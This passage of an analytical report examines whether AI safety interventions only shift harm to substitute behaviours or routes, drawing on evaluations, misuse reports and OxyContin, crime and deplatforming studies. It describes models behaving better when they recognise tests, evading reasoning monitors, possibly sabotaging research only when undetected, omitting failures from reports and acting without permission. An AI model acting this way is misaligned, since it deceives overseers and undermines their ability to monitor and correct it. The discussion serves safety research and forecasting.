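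Researchers could separate the two explanations by making the exercises progressively harder to distinguish from real work. If the newer models still rarely attacked as they became less able to recognise the exercises, the improvement would be real. If they attacked more often, they had been behaving better because they recognised the exercises. Researchers could also measure test recognition in both branches of Anthropic's training experiment. Looking only at runs in which the model did not mention a test would not settle the question, because earlier controlled experiments found that models can behave better under test without saying that they are being tested.

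Records of ordinary work would provide a further check if researchers looked for the same behaviour with the same methods before and after the change in training. However, a model may suspect that even real work is a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model's reasoning referred to being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal work.

### Conflicting evidence on OpenAI's models

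On the institute's exercises, the rate of attempted delivery rose with each generation of OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own alignment tests, however, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, according to the company's safety overview of Astra.

Both results may be correct, because the tests covered different situations. In 89% of the institute's runs, Astra also wrote in its reasoning that its tools were returning invented results, compared with 24% for Sol and less than 10% for the other models. If Astra attacked because it knew the setting was simulated, its attack rate would be lower in real work. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and that a model's belief that it is in a simulation is unreliable; Mythos 5 had claimed to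 be in one while attacking real people.

Greater capability probably explains part of the increase. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so its score of 0% is weak evidence of restraint. A more capable model with the same inclinations would get further and carry out more attacks, even if no safety intervention had pushed it towards them.

OpenAI also reports that Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning, mainly in tests that instructed it to do so. Forecasters should worry most when recorded violations fall while monitoring weakens, because some violations may have become harder to see. The evidence that this happened with Astra is indirect, as OpenAI had told the model to hide and did not catch it doing so spontaneously. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties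 that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### METR's review and the value of a passed test

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

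That doubt affects how much weight a good test result deserves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, that 95% of safe models pass the tests, and that 80% of dangerous ones pass too. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to about 17%. If dangerous models passed just 10% of the time, it would fall to less than 3%. A forecaster therefore needs to know how often a test would catch a model that had the fault.

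Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions. Examples found only in the internal version of the report made the reviewers think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Their conclusion also will not hold for long, because if limited ability is what keeps the risk low, a test result from July is weak evidence about a much more capable successor.

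Tests for sabotage of safety research present the same difficulty. In November 2025, UK AISI reported no sabotage by Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or a preview of Opus 4.5. In April 2026, it found that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 did not attempt sabotage spontaneously either. The institute acknowledged in the first report that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and in the second that every model could distinguish the tests from real use when prompted. One would expect these results from trustworthy models, but also from models that sabotage research only when they expect to get away with it.

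Release decisions can also distort a trend. If a developer shelves a model because it fails an alignment test, this keeps a faulty model from the public but also leaves it out of any comparison of released models. A successor that later passes the same test may have improved broadly or only on what the test measures. Distinguishing the two would require comparing both models on behaviours that played no part in the release decision.

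### Why these trends cannot show substitution

The previous model is a poor guide to what its successor would have done without an intervention. Suppose the old model fabricated test results in 20% of reports and omitted failures in 10%. The developer penalises fabrication, and the next model fabricates results in 2% of reports and omits failures in 18%. If nothing else had changed, omission would have replaced 8 of the 18 percentage points of fabrication removed, so the replaced share p would be about 44%.

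But the new model also takes on longer tasks, which leave more to omit. Suppose that without the penalty it would still have fabricated in 20% of reports but omitted failures in 16%. The penalty would then have added only 2 points of omission, and p would be about 11%. If it would have omitted failures in 20% of reports without the penalty, then the penalty reduced omission and there was no substitution. The published rates would be the same in all three cases.

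Real releases involve several such changes at once. The two versions of Mythos 5, for example, differed in more than the exercises about impossible tasks. Anthropic had also trained the released version with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that learns to ask less might act without permission more often, which would be a clear case of substitution, because a serious fault would replace a mild annoyance. Comparing the two versions cannot show whether this happened, because Anthropic made both changes in the same version.

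Developers also add safeguards to their products, and these stop some kinds of misbehaviour more effectively than others. Anthropic estimated that a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident but only 7% of the research model's. Adding such a safeguard could change which misbehaviours cause harm even if the model's tendencies stayed the same.

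Epidemiologists faced some of these problems, but they could follow one vaccine across many countries that introduced it in different years. There are far fewer released AI models than vaccination programmes to compare, and developers rarely change one thing at a time. Researchers could make the missing comparison by training a second branch from the same checkpoint, like the one Anthropic trained, changing a single intervention, and measuring many behaviours besides the one it targeted.

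## Where users and attackers go when one route is closed

Even comparing a matched pair of models cannot show what people do after a refusal. Someone who is refused help breaking into a company's network or making a fake nude photo of a colleague usually still wants to do it, and may turn to another model or a method that doesn't involve AI.

The replacement formula also covers this kind of displacement, with p as the share of blocked misuse that continues by another route. If an attempt causes average harm s by the old route and s′ by the new one, the block increases net harm when ps′ > s.

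Suppose people try to misuse a model 1,000 times a year, and a filter stops 900 of those attempts. If 30% of the blocked attempts move to a route that is half as harmful, they do as much harm as 135 of the original attempts. Adding the 100 that the filter missed brings the total to 235, about three-quarters less than before. If 80% instead move to a route that is one and a half times as harmful, they do as much harm as 1,080 of the original attempts, and the total rises by 18% to 1,180.

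The value of p depends on whether it measures the share of people or the share of harm that moves to another route. If a tenth of users cause 80% of the harm, and only they switch, p is 10% by people and 80% by harm. Determined users are probably both the most harmful and the most likely to look for another route, so counting people will tend to understate the share of harm that moves.

### Attackers, open models and resold access

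On 24 November 2026, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, including outages and compromised systems. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the officials said attackers were combining widely available attack software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to AI models. Both routes weaken a developer's control, because nobody can shut off a downloaded open model and a reseller can hide the real user.

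The NCSC's account shows that attackers who lose access to a major developer's model still have other AI to use, but it is much weaker evidence that blocking them caused the rise. Some of the attackers may never have used a closed model, and others may be new to AI. Better attack software or more capable open models could have produced the same increase even if no developer had banned anyone. The increase seems to be recent. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

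The new attacks may not be individually worse than the old ones. A later article, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), reports the NCSC's view that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that the software made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave them no new capability. The attacks were easy to detect, and standard security practice could have prevented nearly all of them, though the agency warned that future software might be stealthier. In the harm equation, the number of attacks, n, changed much more than their severity, s.

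The gap between a closed model and its open substitute depends on the task. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed ones. In an evaluation described by Lawfare, the Chinese open model Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which were only one to two months older, but it was worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. An attacker who switches therefore loses little on routine tasks but may lose more on original research.

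### What developers see after a ban or a refusal

Developers' reports on the misuse they detect are a better record of bans than of what happened next. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of all such bans in that period. The number of bans gives a rough indication of how much misuse a company interrupts, but it can't be used to estimate p. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately go elsewhere. An attacker who has moved elsewhere for good looks the same in Anthropic's data as one who has given up.

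Closing an attacker's own account does not prevent access through someone else's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an attacker linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain that they compromised.

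All the cyber operations in that report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, and says that safeguards greatly reduce what those models can do for an attacker. Attackers may have chosen the other models because of those safeguards, or because the other models were cheaper or easier to get. If the safeguards were the reason, some misuse moved to a weaker tool, which reduces harm even if p is 100%.

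The clearest account of a single refusal is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The status report kept most of the plan's themes. The wider network behind the campaign employed at least hundreds of people and ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own equipment.

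The refusal therefore did not prevent this campaign, but the campaign did little visible harm. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, its most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108, and, according to the user, social media companies removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. We can't credit the refusal with this failure, because help from ChatGPT might not have made the campaign more popular. In another case in the same report, someone used a single prompt to produce a batch of posts, which different accounts then published. One post got more than 150,000 views and another got 57. OpenAI thinks the difference came mainly from how many followers each account had.

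OpenAI learned of the Takaichi campaign only because the user came back to have a report edited. Had the user gone to another model for that too, OpenAI would have recorded a successful refusal. The user moved only the work that ChatGPT refused. Combining models in this way seems to be common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of operators who appear to use several models. One of them, a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier disruption, used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed to be meant for other models.

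### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from which it had tried to remove some hacking ability. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the ability had grown as a side effect of general training, and that Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training while keeping ordinary coding tasks. When the company tested exploitation of real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

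This comparison uses the right counterfactual, which is rare for a released model. A before-and-after comparison would have been badly misleading. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3%. The removal lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, while everything else that changed between the two models raised it by 57.

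The benefit is smaller if an attacker can choose another model. Constantin also reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. If Moonshot had released the unrestricted version, the best score among these open models would have been 90.5%, which is 4.8 points higher. Attackers who switch to DeepSeek therefore avoid about half of the reduction. Even 4.8 points may overstate the benefit, because the two models probably fail on partly different tasks, and an attacker who tried both would solve more than either does alone.

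These scores measure what a model can do, not how many attackers would use Kimi, how many would switch, or how much damage the 9.5-point drop would prevent. Removing the material also hurts defenders, who use the same skills to find flaws before attackers do. Moonshot defends open release partly by arguing that it helps people who audit old software.

Sexual deepfake tools would make a good test of displacement, because each image has an identifiable victim and users can choose among many tools. However, no published study appears to have counted such images across several tools before and after one company restricted its own. A fall in the number of images made with the restricted tool would establish q but not p. To estimate p, researchers would have to track how many people find fake images of themselves, whatever tool produced them, in places with and without the restriction.

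### OxyContin and heroin

Researchers have measured displacement much better outside AI. OxyContin, for example, is a brand of slow-release tablets containing oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller. Many people crushed the tablets to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced them in the United States with a version much harder to crush or dissolve.

Reformulating OxyContin to deter abuse reduced its misuse. Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012), in *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin*, surveyed 2,566 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. In the 21 months after the change, the share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% to 12.8%. Among patients who had misused both versions, 24% had found a way to defeat the new one, which resembles vaccine escape. Another 66% had switched to a different opioid, most often heroin,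 which resembles replacement.

Two groups of economists then studied whether the new tablets had increased deaths. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), Alpert, Powell and Pacula compared American states where OxyContin misuse had been common before 2010 with states where it had been rare. If the new tablets pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen faster in the first group. They did, starting just after the tablets changed. The researchers attribute a substantial share of the national increase in heroin deaths to the new tablets.

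In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) looked for the months in which trends in opioid consumption and heroin deaths changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths started to rise in September. Heroin deaths rose faster in places where heroin and prescription opioids had both been easier to get. They conclude that each prescription opioid death the reformulated tablets prevented was replaced by a heroin death, so the combined death rate was no lower.

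Equal numbers of deaths mean that ps′ was about equal to s, which can be true even if not everyone switched. If two-thirds of misusers moved to another opioid, as in the treatment survey, the new drugs would need to have been about one and a half times as deadly per user. This is only a rough illustration, because the survey and the death records cover different people. The survey probably also overstates p, because it covered only people who entered treatment and so missed those who stopped using opioids without help.

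Heroin use can also spread hepatitis C, because people often inject the drug and some share needles. *A Transitioning Epidemic* (Powell, Alpert and Pacula, 2019) found that after OxyContin was reformulated, hepatitis C infection rates rose by 222% in states with above-median OxyContin misuse and by 75% in the others. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) found that deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl later grew faster in states with more OxyContin misuse. An evaluation that stopped after three years would have missed much of this harm.

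Heroin was also spreading for other reasons, and states with a lot of OxyContin misuse may have been more vulnerable to it anyway, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the whole increase to these factors. The studies are less informative about how many people never started misusing opioids because the new tablets were less attractive, a benefit that would build up slowly. They establish that the switch to heroin cancelled the benefit in deaths for several years, but they don't rule out a benefit later on.

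### Crime that moves and benefits that spread

Critics of local policing argue that it only moves crime nearby. Criminologists test this by counting crimes in the targeted area, in a zone around it and in a comparison area further away. If crime in the surrounding zone rises relative to the comparison area, some crime may have moved there. If it falls relative to the comparison area, the benefit has spread, perhaps because offenders don't know exactly where the extra policing stops. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits, and it corresponds to cross-protection.

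Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 checks for whether crime had moved or benefits had spread. Crime appeared to move in 26% of the checks, and benefits appeared to spread in 27%. They could compare the size of the effects in 13 of the studies. When crime moved to nearby areas in these studies, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction in the targeted area.

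The 26% figure is the share of checks that found some displacement, not the share of crime that moved, so it is not an estimate of p. A case from West Germany gives a more direct estimate. From 1980, police there could fine motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet, which made stealing a motorcycle risky for anyone who hadn't brought a helmet. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) reports that motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to 54,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000. Even if every extra car theft was a displaced motorcycle theft, p was only about 6%, though a stolen car is usually a greater loss.

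Policing hot spots, which are small high-crime areas, has produced similar results. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 78 tests and found notable reductions in crime in 62. In the studies that measured effects on nearby areas, crime was more likely to fall there too than to move there from the hot spot.

In the largest experiment, by contrast, property crime appeared to move to nearby streets. In 2016, Bogotá randomly assigned 1,919 streets to receive doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as street lighting, both or neither. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) found modest and uncertain reductions in crime on the treated streets, and could rule out a fall of more than 2% to 3% in the city's total crime. Homicides and rapes may have fallen by about 5% across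 the city, but the evidence was only suggestive. Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes of passion may be easier to prevent than crimes of calculation, because a thief who plans ahead can choose another street.

These studies can miss displacement beyond the next few streets or into another kind of offence. An increase spread across a whole city is hard to detect. The low estimates of p in the reviews are therefore more reliable for opportunists than for professional criminals.

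### Online communities after a ban

Online communities are a closer comparison to AI misuse, because moving between them is easy and leaves traces that researchers can count. In 2015, Reddit banned several forums for harassment, including one for mocking fat people and one for racism. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) compared the forums' members with similar users elsewhere on Reddit, using more than 100 million posts and comments. More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

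A larger ban, in which Reddit closed about 2,000 forums in 2020, had weaker effects. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed nearly 17,000 affected users and found that 15.6% left Reddit. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, as measured by software that scores how abusive a comment is. But an average can hide a small group whose behaviour gets much worse, and here about 5% of users became more than 70% more toxic.

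Neither study had data on what people did after leaving Reddit. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two communities that moved to their own websites: r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. After the move, both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers, but the people who moved from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before. Total harm could have risen or fallen, depending on how much harm a smaller but more extreme group can do.

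*Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali, Saeed and colleagues, 2021) found a similar trade-off among suspended Reddit and Twitter users who had joined Gab, a site with looser rules. They became more active and more toxic there, but their potential audience was smaller.

When a whole platform closed, its users moved almost all of their activity elsewhere. Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline in January 2021 after Amazon stopped hosting it. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) used web browsing records from 112,705 people in the United States. The closure raised the chance that an active Parler user would visit another fringe site on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on computers (interval 5.9 to 15.9) and by 15.9 points on phones (interval 10.2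 to 21.7). These visits made up for the lost use of Parler, so total activity on fringe sites did not fall. The study measured visits, so it does not show whether the users became more extreme.

### Which cases resemble AI misuse

| Case | Replaced share | Severity of the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| OxyContin | High among people in treatment | Higher per user, enough to cancel the fall in deaths |
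| Local crime prevention | Usually low, and sometimes benefits spread | Usually similar offences nearby |
| Property crime in Bogotá | Apparently high | Similar |
| Reddit communities that moved | Partial | More toxic in one of two cases, with less activity |
| Parler | Close to complete for daily activity | Not measured |

Strength of demand is a good reason to choose one case over another. A dependent drug user will try hard to find a substitute, and so will a government agency or a criminal group that earns its living from attacks. For them, the OxyContin and Parler cases suggest starting with a high p. Someone who asks a chatbot for something harmful out of curiosity or a passing grudge is more like the opportunistic motorcycle thief who is deterred by needing a helmet. A single average for all misuse would therefore predict neither group's behaviour well.

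The crime studies are a less reliable guide here because users can switch so easily. A burglar knows certain streets and has to travel to reach others, but a person can open another chatbot in seconds, and someone who has downloaded an open model already has an alternative. Curious users may therefore switch more often than the crime reviews suggest. But running a large open model takes money and skill, which would discourage some of them until a company or reseller offers easy access.

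Online communities also depend on other people in a way that most AI misuse does not. A forum that moves is less attractive if half its members stay behind, which probably helps explain why the Reddit communities shrank. An attacker can switch models without anyone else doing so. The Reddit results are therefore a better guide to AI personas that spread through groups of users, or to forums where people swap prompts, than to attacks on computer networks. Influence operations are an intermediate case, because the operator can switch models alone but still needs an audience.

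None of the three cases is a good guide to the severity of an AI substitute. Heroin was deadlier than the tablets it replaced, whereas an open model is often somewhat weaker than the closed model that refused, which would make s′ smaller than s. But nobody monitors a model that runs on the user's own computer. A developer can notice an attack carried out through its service, stop it and warn the victims, as Anthropic did in several of its cases, but not once the attacker has moved to an open model. A weaker model could therefore do more damage if the attack goes unnoticed for longer.

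The substitute can also become more dangerous after people have moved to it. Fentanyl later made the illegal opioid supply far deadlier than it had been in 2010. Open models are changing faster than the opioid supply did. Moonshot's score for exploiting software flaws more than doubled from one model to the next, even with the hacking material removed. A forecaster who measures how dangerous the new route is in the month of a ban would need to measure it again after each major open release.

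## Calculating the net effect of a safety intervention

To apply Nurhonen and Auranen's vaccine formula to AI, a forecaster needs to add the number of times people use the system, which the intervention may change, and cross-protection, which their model leaves out. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener call the new harms that a protective policy introduces "countervailing risks" and argue for weighing them against the policy's benefits. For a safety intervention, these harms come mainly from substitutes.

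### The formula

The symbols below describe one year.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of uses, such as tasks given to a coding agent |
| r₁, s₁ | Targeted behaviour: events per use, and average harm per event (severity) |
| r₂, s₂ | The same for the substitute |
| r₃, s₃ | The same for another behaviour that the intervention may reduce |
| q | Share of the targeted behaviour that the intervention removes |
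| p | Extra substitute events for each targeted event removed |
| c₃ | Share of behaviour 3 that the intervention removes through cross-protection |

Without the intervention, total harm is

H = N(r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + r₃s₃ + …)

where the dots stand for any further behaviours, each with its own r, s and c. The intervention lowers the targeted rate to (1 − q)r₁, raises the substitute's rate to r₂ + pqr₁ and lowers the rate of behaviour 3 to (1 − c₃)r₃. If use and severity stay the same, total harm becomes

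H* = N[(1 − q)r₁s₁ + (r₂ + pqr₁)s₂ + (1 − c₃)r₃s₃ + …]

Subtracting H gives the net harm:

H* − H = −N[qr₁(s₁ − ps₂) + c₃r₃s₃ + …]

A negative result means that the intervention reduces harm. With one substitute and no cross-protection, the result is zero when

p = s₁ / s₂

This is the break-even p. If the substitute does ten times as much damage per event as the targeted behaviour, harm rises once p exceeds 0.1. If it does half as much, the break-even p is 2, and even one-for-one replacement leaves a benefit. As in the vaccine model, q does not affect the break-even. Cross-protection raises the break-even to

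p = s₁ / s₂ + (c₃r₃s₃ + …) / (qr₁s₂)

If there are several substitutes, the forecaster replaces ps₂ with the sum of each substitute's p times its severity. These values of p can add up to more than 1, for instance if an agent that is prevented from making one large unauthorised change makes three small ones instead.

Rates must use the same unit as N. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a harm can seem improbable in a single interaction but likely over a year of use by many people. At one event per million tasks, a product that handles a billion tasks a year would cause about 1,000 events.

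It also helps to calculate the change in harm separately for each group of users and then add up the changes. Nurhonen and Auranen did this for age groups and warn that pooling the groups can bias predictions. For AI, the important division may be between curious users and determined attackers.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) uses a similar calculation to estimate how much harm AI misuse adds. For each route to harm, it multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the average harm per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. It also adjusts for how a developer releases the model. Open weights can increase harm because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. If some users remove them, q is lower than in the developer's tests.

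### A worked example

In this example, a coding agent handles a million tasks a year and fabricates test results in 10% of them. That makes 100,000 targeted events, each with a severity of 1. A penalty removes 90% of these events. The substitute behaviour, selective omission, did not occur before the penalty and has a severity of 3. Other behaviours do not change.

| | p = 0.2 | p = 1/3 | p = 0.4 |
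|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications left | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| New omissions | 18,000 | 30,000 | 36,000 |
| Harm from omissions | 54,000 | 90,000 | 108,000 |
| Total harm | 64,000 | 100,000 | 118,000 |
| Change in harm | −36% | 0 | +18% |

These percentages are relative to the harm from fabrication alone. If other misbehaviours also did 100,000 units of harm and the penalty left them unchanged, the 36% fall would be an 18% fall in total harm. If the penalty instead reduced the harm from those other misbehaviours by a fifth, the break-even p would rise from 0.33 to about 0.41. At p = 0.4, total harm would then fall from 200,000 to 198,000.

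A severity of 3 is plausible even if an omission and a fabrication would do the same damage if unnoticed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines severity as the potential damage multiplied by the chance that nobody reverses it. To reverse the damage, someone has to detect the event in time and then repair it. If monitors catch 80% of fabrications and 10% of omissions, and staff can repair 87% of the events caught, about 30% of the potential damage from fabrications remains, compared with 91% for omissions. Omissions are then three times as severe only because they are harder to detect.

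Better monitoring can therefore turn a forecast increase in harm into a decrease, even if the model's behaviour stays the same. If monitors caught half of the omissions, the severity ratio would drop from 3 to about 1.9, and total harm at p = 0.4 would fall by 23% instead of rising by 18%.

With the original monitors, the developer could hardly tell whether total harm had fallen, as it does if p is 0.2, or risen, as it does if p is 0.4. The monitors recorded 80,000 fabrications before the penalty. Afterwards they record 8,000 fabrications in both cases, plus 1,800 omissions if p is 0.2 or 3,600 if p is 0.4. Recorded events fall by about 88% in the first case and 86% in the second. Weighting them by severity helps only a little, because the falls become 83% and 77% and either result would still look like a success.

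### When p is uncertain

A forecaster will rarely know p well enough to use a single value. If p has a 50% chance of being 0.1, a 30% chance of being 0.2 and a 20% chance of being 0.4, harm changes by −63%, −36% or +18% respectively. Weighting these changes by their probabilities gives an expected fall of about 39%, with a 20% chance that harm rises. The forecast should include both numbers, because a developer might accept the expected benefit but still want a plan in case harm rises.

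The same example shows the value of learning p before release. A developer who knew that p was 0.4 would withhold the penalty, so harm would stay the same instead of rising by 18%. Avoiding that rise increases the expected fall in harm from 38.7% to 42.3%. But waiting also delays the benefit. Over a one-year product life, delaying the penalty to study p is worthwhile only if the study takes less than about a month, even if it determines p exactly. If the developer can easily reverse the penalty, it makes more sense to introduce it and measure p while it is in place.

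Severity is usually uncertain too, and it may rise with p. Suppose the substitute's severity is 2 when p is 0.1, 3 when p is 0.2 and 5.5 when p is 0.4. Its average is still 3, but the expected fall in harm shrinks from 39% to 25%, and in the worst case harm more than doubles. A forecaster who multiplied the average p by the average severity would miss this. Such a link is plausible because a fault that graders rarely notice is more likely to replace the targeted one and also does more damage before anyone corrects it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* describes a similar problem with capable attackers, who hide their traces and so make recovery less likely when the potential damage is greatest.

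When there are more than a few possible values, a computer can do the averaging. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each quantity. A program then draws a value for each at random, calculates the harm and repeats the process many times. The results give the probability of each outcome, such as the chance that damage exceeds a given sum in a year. To forecast net harm, the program should use the same draw of N, r₁ and s₁ for the world with the intervention and the world without it. Otherwise, random differences between the two worlds would look like effects of the intervention.

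Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a filter has the same percentage effect at any level of crime, this tenfold range changes the size of the net effect but not its sign. Uncertainty about p and the severity ratio can change the sign, so a forecaster should usually spend more effort on those.

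### Substitution that takes years

A penalty can suppress a misbehaviour immediately, but substitution takes time, so the forecast needs a separate value of p for each period. In the worked example, suppose p is zero in the first year and rises by 0.1 a year to 0.4 in the fifth. Compared with no penalty, yearly harm then changes by −90%, −63%, −36%, −9% and +18%. The penalty would look almost completely successful if it were evaluated after only one year.

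A penalty can also increase harm in a given year while cumulative harm remains lower than it would have been without the penalty. By the end of the fourth year, the penalty has prevented 198,000 units of harm. If p then stays at 0.4, the penalty adds 18,000 units each year, which would cancel the earlier reduction after 11 years. The penalty may well be worth having if a new model replaces this one after three years. If the developer keeps the model longer, withdrawing the penalty in the fifth year would help only if the omissions also stopped.

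The reformulation of OxyContin caused delayed harm of this kind. Total overdose deaths changed little in the first few years, which Evans and colleagues studied, but Powell and Pacula followed overdoses until 2017 and found that the total eventually rose. They estimate that in a state where OxyContin misuse had been one standard deviation higher, the reformulation caused 4.7 additional overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017. They also found no sign that the new tablets prevented people from becoming dependent in the first place, since first-time admissions to treatment rose faster in states where misuse had been higher.

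Nurhonen and Auranen suggest a way to check a forecast before the system has settled. The forecaster sets q to the suppression observed so far and compares predicted replacement with actual replacement. If the penalty has removed 45% of 100,000 fabrications, a forecaster who assumed a p of 0.2 would expect 9,000 new omissions. If there are 18,000, p is probably closer to 0.4. A low count is less reassuring, because substitutes may appear late, as they did after pneumococcal vaccination.

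### More use and greater trust

A safer product may attract more users, but only the extra use that the intervention causes counts against it. If use doubles for unrelated reasons and p is 0.2, harm in the worked example rises from 100,000 to 128,000. A before-and-after comparison would show a 28% increase, but harm would have reached 200,000 without the penalty, so the penalty reduced it by 36%. The penalty itself would have to increase use by 56% to cancel this reduction. Even then, the extra use may do people some good, and some of it may have moved from a rival product with similar faults, so some of the harm would have happened anyway.

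Environmental researchers call this kind of offset a rebound effect. *Position* (2026) notes that assessments of more efficient AI models leave out the wider deployment and higher demand that efficiency can cause.

People may also give a trusted agent longer tasks and check it less. If each step has a probability h of causing harm and nobody reviews the work for T steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is

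1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If each step independently has a one in 1,000 risk of error, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200. Doubling the number of steps can at most double this chance, although *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, which uses the same formula, describes the increase as faster than proportional. The damage may still more than double if later steps build on an error that an earlier review would have caught.

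To include these responses, let b be the fraction by which the intervention reduces harm per use if people behave as before. Let g be the fractional increase in use that it causes, and u the increase in harm per use because people check less or take more risks. Then

H* / H = (1 + g)(1 + u)(1 − b)

If b is 36%, a 20% increase in use and a 30% increase in harm per use together cancel the benefit almost exactly.

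Users may rely more on agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they may have changed how they supervised it instead of supervising it less. The study also did not test whether a safety measure caused the change, so it does not give a value for u.

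Research on other safety measures suggests that u is often small. Economists and psychologists call the effect risk compensation. In the best-known study of it, published in 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset new car-safety standards by driving more dangerously. *Give PrEP a chance* reports that later research proved his results wrong.

Studies disagree about whether face masks led people to take more risks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data and found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home. The researchers could not tell whether this raised or lowered transmission overall. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that any risk compensation was at best partial, and *No evidence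 that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior* found none.

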